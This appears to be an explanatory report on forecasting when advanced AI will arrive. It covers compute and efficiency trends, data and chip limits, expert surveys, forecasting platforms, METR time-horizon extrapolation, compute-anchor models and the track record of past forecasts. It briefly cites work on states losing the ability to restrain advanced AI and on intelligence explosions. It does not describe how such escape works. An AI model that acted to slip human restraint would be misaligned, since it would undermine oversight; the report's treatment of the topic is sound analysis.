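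*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives even more weight to compute. It attributes frontier progress mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold rise in training compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from methods that all developers share. If compute grew fivefold a year, the shared gain was only about 1.5× a year. Methods specific to one developer made a larger difference, with gaps of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability, so a world average is a poor guide to the efficiency of any particular project.

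The Epoch AI essay estimates that efficiency grows about 10× a year once work after initial training is included, with the wide interval given in the table. The evidence supports little more than saying that it grows several-fold a year. That range is uncomfortably wide for governments. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year and warns that compute thresholds will have to fall as efficiency rises. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP today. After three years at 3×, a developer would need 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example could supply in three and a half months. After three years at 60×, a single chip could do the work in two weeks.

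### Data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. According to the Epoch AI essay, tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two designs are not that different. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, material written by other models, and practice tasks aimed at particular skills. They can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

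Token counts capture none of this. Spending on data might be a better measure. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies themselves spend on data.

The supply of human writing is finite, and exponentially growing demand would exhaust even a large stock quickly. If datasets keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a stock of text ten times the size of today's largest dataset would last two and a half years, and a stock a hundred times the size would last five. A tenfold error in measuring the stock therefore moves the date the text runs out by only two and a half years.

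If human-written text runs short, developers can reuse good text, generate more with existing models, or train on problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. These substitutes probably work best in fields with checkable answers, so a shortage could slow progress in some abilities much more than in others. Cunningham and colleagues record disagreement about whether a lack of data will slow AI progress overall. The 2024 study of algorithmic progress found that most improvements let developers get more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

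### Researchers and the compute they need

Headcounts at frontier companies have grown two- to threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow at only about 23% a year, so a forecaster who applies the sector's rate to a leading project could greatly underestimate its growth. Neither figure measures talent, and the company headcounts don't distinguish researchers from other staff, such as salespeople.

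Researchers need compute to test their ideas. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of its products. Nearly all the rest went to experiments and other preparatory work. This matters for forecasts because AI systems can now do some research work. If compute for experiments is scarce, a company that adds many researchers, human or artificial, may still progress little faster than before.

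The AI production function that Dafoe wanted could settle the question, because it would show how well one input can substitute for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as in Dafoe's formula, where the scarcest input limits progress. At high values, a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and a company gets ten times the research labour but no extra compute. Its research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.6, 3.2-fold if σ is 1, 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0.

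*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Compute has become much cheaper relative to salaries. If a company responds by buying much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, based on 27 observations from 2014 to 2024.

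They then changed one assumption. Realistic experiments grow as frontier models grow, so researchers may need a certain number of near-frontier experiments rather than a certain amount of compute. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

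The data cannot show which of these versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant but not one third, the error would have little effect on the estimate of σ. If the ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong, the second one badly.

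Some experience inside the companies supports the second version. According to the Epoch AI essay, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. But better researchers may design experiments that need less compute, or choose more promising ones. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two researchers who co-wrote "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" said that the evidence for such a bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

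Companies could narrow the uncertainty with little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but informed ones, because these managers weigh staff against compute every week.

### Chips, power and capital

Several of the trends behind the fivefold annual growth in training compute can't continue for long. Developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. It expects frontier runs to reach this length around 2027. If run times then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference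 by buying more chips or linking several sites.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. The leading companies can outpace this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that once they hold most of them, growth in their computing power will depend on total chip production. Finished systems need both the chips and fast memory, which only a few manufacturers can make, and a shortage of either delays them.

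Electricity limits the size of individual data centres. The largest are approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. A developer therefore has to secure power and land well before it knows what its next model will need. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. Meta plans a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Running at 40% of peak speed, that site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day.

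Money may prove the hardest limit. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion training run today will be followed by a $150 billion one in four years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around 3× a year and that investors supply most of what the companies spend. Investment in AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and speeding it up further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

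Investors may also decide that the returns do not justify the cost. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) concludes that training compute is growing faster than a profit-maximising company would choose under most of the assumptions it considers. The exception is a market in which customers' willingness to pay for better models declines only slightly as quality rises. According to the Epoch AI dashboard, the main trends nonetheless appear set to continue through 2030. They could, but only if investors keep paying for growth that current revenue does not cover.

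### What a count of compute misses

Compute is still the easiest input to count. Chips are physical objects with known makers and speeds, and they use so much electricity that a large collection is hard to hide. A FLOP is also the same unit in every country. Ideas are much harder to track because a single employee can take them to a rival company.

The usual count leaves out post-training. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. Developers used this method to train the first "reasoning" models to work through a problem before answering. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that these models' gain on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to roughly ten times the compute. But companies publish so little about post-training that outsiders can't work out a trend.

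Developers can also shift compute between training and use. Research cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a developer can cut the compute needed per answer about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training. Conversely, a model with modest training can perform well if it uses more compute on each question. Distillation also hides compute, because the figure for the small model usually leaves out the compute used to train the large model it learned from.

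Officials who rank models by training compute can misjudge which is most capable. By outside estimates, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. The Epoch AI essay also puts GPT-5's training compute at around a fifth of Grok 4's. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the highest of the three, against 2.51 for Grok 4 and 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

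## How are arrival dates forecast?

To get a date from a count of inputs, a forecaster also has to judge how much of each input a capability needs before anyone has built it. Some forecasters address this by asking many people for their own estimates. Others extend a trend in what AI systems can already do, or build a model that links compute to ability.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Its staff e-mail people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, and ask when machines will reach various milestones, including HLMI. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the newest survey. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results weren't published until September 2026, so the answers predate nearly two years of new models.

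| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Distance at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

The dates in the table come from Portfolio's account of the new edition. The forecast arrival date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then became 12 years earlier in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT.

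AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents for the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist after each of three fixed numbers of years, and asked others for the years by which that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps for turning these answers into one date. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every year, and then combines the curves. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

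Both steps need judgement calls. Suppose analysts average the curves, and half the respondents are almost sure that HLMI will come around 2035 while the other half are almost sure of 2095. The average climbs to about 50% in the late 2030s and stays there for decades. A few extra respondents on one side could move the reported 50% date by half a century, even if nobody changed their mind. Real answers are spread more evenly, but an exact year such as 2042 still looks more precise than the opinions behind it justify.

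Sarma and colleagues report that switching between logically equivalent wordings of a question can shift estimates for the same definition by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the forecast date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts has kept nearly all its questions the same between surveys, so the change in the date is more informative than the date itself.

The unexplained gap between the dates for tasks and for whole occupations is far larger, and it appears in every edition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation of labour, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The combined 50% date was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the newest edition. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap from HLMI to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability.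 But AI Impacts asked when all occupations would become fully *automatable*, which is also a question about capability. Perhaps people imagine something harder when they think about particular jobs than when they think about "every task" in the abstract. Nobody has shown which way of asking produces more accurate forecasts.

A forecast's early dates matter as well as its median, because an easy precaution can be worthwhile even if the chance of early arrival is low. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

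For the newest edition of its survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The team checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the views of the 90% who didn't reply are still unknown. The team also suspects that staff of frontier companies, who see new models first, are underrepresented in the sample.

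### Platforms and panels

Most published researchers have no particular practice at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, takes predictions from anybody, combines them into a community forecast, and scores the forecasters once the outcome is known. Scoring requires questions that an outsider can settle. To count as "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a single system must pass a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The list for the "first general AI system" is harder and includes assembling a complicated model car, which requires some command of robotics.

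In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind used to put AGI 50 years away, but by 2025 put it about five years away, even where the test involves robots. The questions specify precise tests, but a system could pass all of them and still be of little use in an office. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in these.

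The Forecasting Research Institute selects its forecasters. It puts monthly questions to a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, known as LEAP, and compares their answers with the public's (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also consults superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

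The condition is easy to overlook. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

The experts' probability must therefore reach 50% some years after 2050. The multiplication is only rough, because the two medians may come from different people. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

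The panelists were also predicting one another's future opinions, and the institute has had trouble with questions of this type before. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first presented one result for 2030 as the probability of rapid AI progress. It had asked panelists what percentage of them would later pick the "rapid" scenario as closest to reality, and the average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer if he expected 23% of his colleagues to pick "rapid". After criticism, the institute restored the original wording.

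### Extending a trend in ability

Opinions can lag behind events, so many forecasters prefer to start from measured results. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, because the model may finish much faster or not at all.

METR uses more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It lets the model attempt them, records successes and failures, and fits a falling S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve is simplest to write as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

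odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon to be at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published that November, gives the same model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so k must be about 1, and each doubling of a task's length halves the odds. On this curve, the model would succeed at a one-hour task 94% of the time and at a task of one working month (167 hours) 9% of the time.

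The forecaster estimates a date by measuring how quickly the horizon doubles and assuming that it will keep doubling at that rate. A horizon of 16 hours must double about 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, because 16 × 2^3.4 is about 167, while a horizon of 4 hours must double about 5.4 times.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches a working month after | 80% horizon reaches a working month after |
|---|---|---|
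| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 207 days | 23 months | 37 months |

The forecast dates, counted from March 2026, range from January 2027 to the spring of 2029. The 80% dates are always two doublings later than the 50% dates, because a model that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long. Which column matters depends on the use. A criminal who can easily try again may accept a 50% success rate, whereas a company replacing an employee would probably find even 80% too low.

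The rows differ because they cover different years. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023, compared with roughly seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later estimated the doubling time of the 80% horizon at a little over four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Recent years are a better guide if something lasting has changed, such as the training method, but a worse one if companies have made a few quick gains that they can't repeat.

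The measurement itself adds a smaller uncertainty. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is a third of one doubling, or about six weeks at the four-month pace. The ceiling of the task set is a bigger problem. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is almost exactly where the example above begins. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, every date in the middle column falls one doubling time earlier.

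Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, eventually become saturated, meaning that models answer nearly everything correctly and the test can no longer show which model is better. Sarma and colleagues write that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI had declared the set saturated. A benchmark can also mislead before it is saturated if its questions have leaked into the training data.

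Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, using the same idea as the scale of Ho and colleagues. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that together best fit all the known scores. Because some models have taken both old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones, the scale can continue after the old ones become too easy to distinguish new models. On this index GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. According to Epoch AI's figures for September 2026, the best score rose by 14 points a year over the previous two years.

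Ministers can't easily interpret index points, and no score marks the arrival of AGI, so forecasters translate the index into time horizons. Naam gives the usual rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the pace that others have measured directly. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule was fitted to models that METR had already tested. OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that the company has shared figures over time for its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Perplexity can't saturate as test scores do, but it is an even less direct sign of what a model can do at work.

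Recent progress may also be faster than either trend predicts. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigation found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right, because growth in spending will run into limits of money and chips sooner than self-reinforcing improvement in AI will.

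Naam mainly objects to using benchmarks as a stand-in for work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks their own researchers give to AI. Naam reads these as showing that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates of these task lengths from the Capabilities Index would have been 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

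Part of this gap is to be expected, because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Employees may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, in which case flat results would hide real progress. And a constant gap shifts the forecast date fairly little, since a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implies. If that continues, no fixed correction will make the extrapolation accurate. A few months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but they directly measure the kind of work whose automation is being forecast.

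### From compute to a date

A trend in results doesn't show what causes it, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the supply of chips slowed. Compute-based models are meant to address this. The forecaster estimates how much training compute the capability would require, projects how fast effective compute will grow, and finds the year in which projected compute reaches the requirement.

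Estimating how much compute is required is the hard part. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology in a 2020 draft report. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, then thirty years of life, or about 10^9 seconds, come to 10^24 operations. This was the lowest of her "anchors", or estimates of the compute required. The highest was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 operations. Several anchors in between were estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network roughly the size of the brain. Cotra weighted the anchors and arrived at a median of about 2050 for AI that would transform the world as the industrial revolution did. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040.

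The largest training runs now use hundreds of times more compute than the raw lifetime figure, and they have not produced transformative AI. Cotra gave that anchor little weight, but its failure shows how loosely biology constrains the compute requirement. Errors in the requirement shift the forecast date less when compute grows quickly. Suppose two forecasters estimate it at 10^31 and 10^36 FLOP, a 100,000-fold difference. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, their dates differ by 4.3 years, compared with more than seven years at fivefold growth.

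In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modeled the arrival of advanced AI as the gradual automation of the economy's cognitive tasks rather than a single moment. Some of those tasks are in AI research and chip design, so partial automation speeds up the rest. His central estimate was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. That period could matter more to a government than the date it starts or ends, because it is the time left to respond once the effects are obvious.

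The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, combined this approach with METR's measurements in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model begins with a milestone called the Automated Coder, at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The user chooses the time horizon that such a system would need. The model converts this horizon into the effective compute required, based on how the two have risen together. It then projects the growth of effective compute, including some speedup from AI that already does part of the coding.

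Besides coding, a researcher has to choose which experiments are worth running. AI systems acquire this skill, which the group calls research taste, in the second stage. The third stage is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster until they far exceed the best humans. This happens only if the systems improve quickly enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

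A few assumptions dominate the result, as a simplified calculation shows. Starting again from 16 hours and a doubling time of four months, an Automated Coder arrives after 28 months if it needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and after 54 months if it needs a hundred working years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the waits shrink to 21 and 30 months, so the required horizon matters much less. Any horizon would then be reached within 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on never adds up to more than 40. The assumption that doubling times shrink therefore largely determines the forecast, and the historical data are too short and noisy to confirm or refute a change of 10% per doubling.

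AI Futures Project has made large revisions to its forecasts. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its forecasts slightly in the next update. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update whose title includes the claim that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

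These medians also include adjustments to the model's output. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, who works on the model with Kokotajlo, put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's date. He put AI that outperforms top experts a year and a half earlier than the model's date, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy. Such adjustments are reasonable, and the group is open about them, but they mean that the final forecast depends on somebody's judgement, as a survey does.

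### Comparing the medians

| Event | Forecaster | Median date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company would sooner lose its human coders than its AI | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| One system passes a short list of tests | Metaculus | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| One system passes harder tests, including robotics | Metaculus | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Astral Codex Ten | 2034 | Undated |
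| Machines do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | AI Impacts survey | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| The same | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| Machines could fill every occupation | AI Impacts survey | 2098 | December 2024 |

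These dates span 70 years, but much of that range doesn't reflect disagreement about AI. Kokotajlo's milestone concerns one kind of work at one company, so he could accept every later date in the table without contradicting himself. The two Metaculus dates are also compatible, because the second is for a harder set of tests. The 56-year gap between the AI Impacts dates is unlikely to reflect different knowledge of AI, since both dates come from one survey of the same researchers.

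Forecasters really disagree when some expect a harder event sooner than others expect an easier one. HLMI must be able to do every task, including physical ones, and the AI Impacts respondents expect it by 2042. The institute's experts don't expect a system confined mostly to desk work until 2050 or later, even though they answered more than a year afterwards and had seen much stronger models. Their question set a somewhat higher standard, that of a top professional rather than an ordinary worker, and was asked in a different way, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that the disagreement is real, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still come to very different views.

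Much of the factual dispute is about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported by Playtech, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods would be enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is needed has little reason to extend a trend in compute or time horizons, because nobody can say when the breakthrough will come. Astral Codex Ten mostly relies on the trend, but allows for a possible world shortage of compute around 2028 and for AI research done by AI either accelerating sharply or fizzling out. The resulting forecast is a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045.

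Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models. But these methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The AI Futures Project builds METR's horizons into its model, Astral Codex Ten cites METR's chart of them, and researchers and Metaculus forecasters can look at that chart before they answer. If Naam is right that success on METR's tasks is a poor guide to real work, most of the early dates in the table will be wrong for the same reason.

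## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and hundreds of smaller forecasts about AI can now be scored, although a forecast of HLMI for 2042 can't be yet.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date or range of dates for when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The researchers then compared how far ahead the event lay in predictions by experts, predictions by non-experts, and predictions that had already failed.

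The predicted dates for AI varied so widely that gaps of half a century between them were common. Predictors most often expected AI in 16 to 25 years, a range that accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 failed predictions showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that newer predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They found no support for the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

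The conclusion about experts rests on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model. As a result, several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by people who were neither researchers nor futurists. These differences don't show which group is right.

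The study is also weaker evidence that AI forecasts are inaccurate than its reputation suggests. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed were bound to be wrong, because human-level AI did not yet exist. Someone who said in 2012 that it was twenty years away was predicting 2032, a date few forecasters would now call foolish. The collection probably also leans towards early dates. AI Impacts suspects that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

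### Questions with known answers

A fairer test uses questions that can be settled either way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease to 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 with known answers, four of which concerned AI performance. The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

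| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The institute's later expert panel, LEAP, also forecast too little progress. Its median forecast for the best 2026 score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14%, but a model reached 33%.

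To judge probabilities like these, researchers look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events. If she is well calibrated, about ten of them will happen. If 20 happen, her probabilities were too low. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knew only that about a fifth of such events happen could answer 20% every time and be well calibrated, without helping anyone tell which ten to expect.

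Four questions are far too few to measure calibration, especially when they are closely related. If the four AI results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But one cause, faster progress in language models than expected, probably explains most of them. If an olympiad gold could only happen when the other three results did, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The superforecasters clearly underestimated progress in language models, but it would be wrong to count this as four separate failures.

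They weren't sceptical about technology in general, either. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected it to be cheaper still. It actually cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat the rule. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

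### One year ahead

One-year forecasts have been more accurate, at least for test scores. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest website asked readers to predict what AI would achieve by the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
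| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
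| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two of the tests and too low on two others, including Cybench. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because models that are good at hacking attract scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because forecasters thought developers would train their models specifically for it.

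Survey respondents underestimated AI revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were hardly pessimistic about AI progress. They also greatly overestimated public concern about technology.

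At the time, OpenAI rated its models' dangers as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, and the survey also asked respondents for the probability that each rating would rise. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If the three were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities would see all three rise about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3), so the result is weak evidence about the group's calibration. The forecasters' one identifiable mistake was to doubt that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

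Forecasts for 2026 have sometimes been too low as well. In mid-January, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast the 50% time horizon on software tasks, and by early March its author thought the figure clearly too conservative.

### Forecasts that came too early

Public figures, by contrast, have more often overestimated AI. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts about that year and finds that most of them were overestimates. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025, which was mostly false. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September it wasn't. Another forecaster said that within six months Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, would be good enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs. It replaced far fewer. The collection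 isn't a fair sample, since people who expect little to happen next year rarely announce it.

Consumers have been slow to adopt agents of this kind. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the agent-based web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users, and that a trial of OpenAI's checkout service with Walmart was disappointing. Agents did much better at programming. By January 2026, according to Observer, the head of Anthropic's coding tool claimed that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. This loose claim by an employee suggests that Amodei's forecast may have come true at his own company, several months late. The forecast didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

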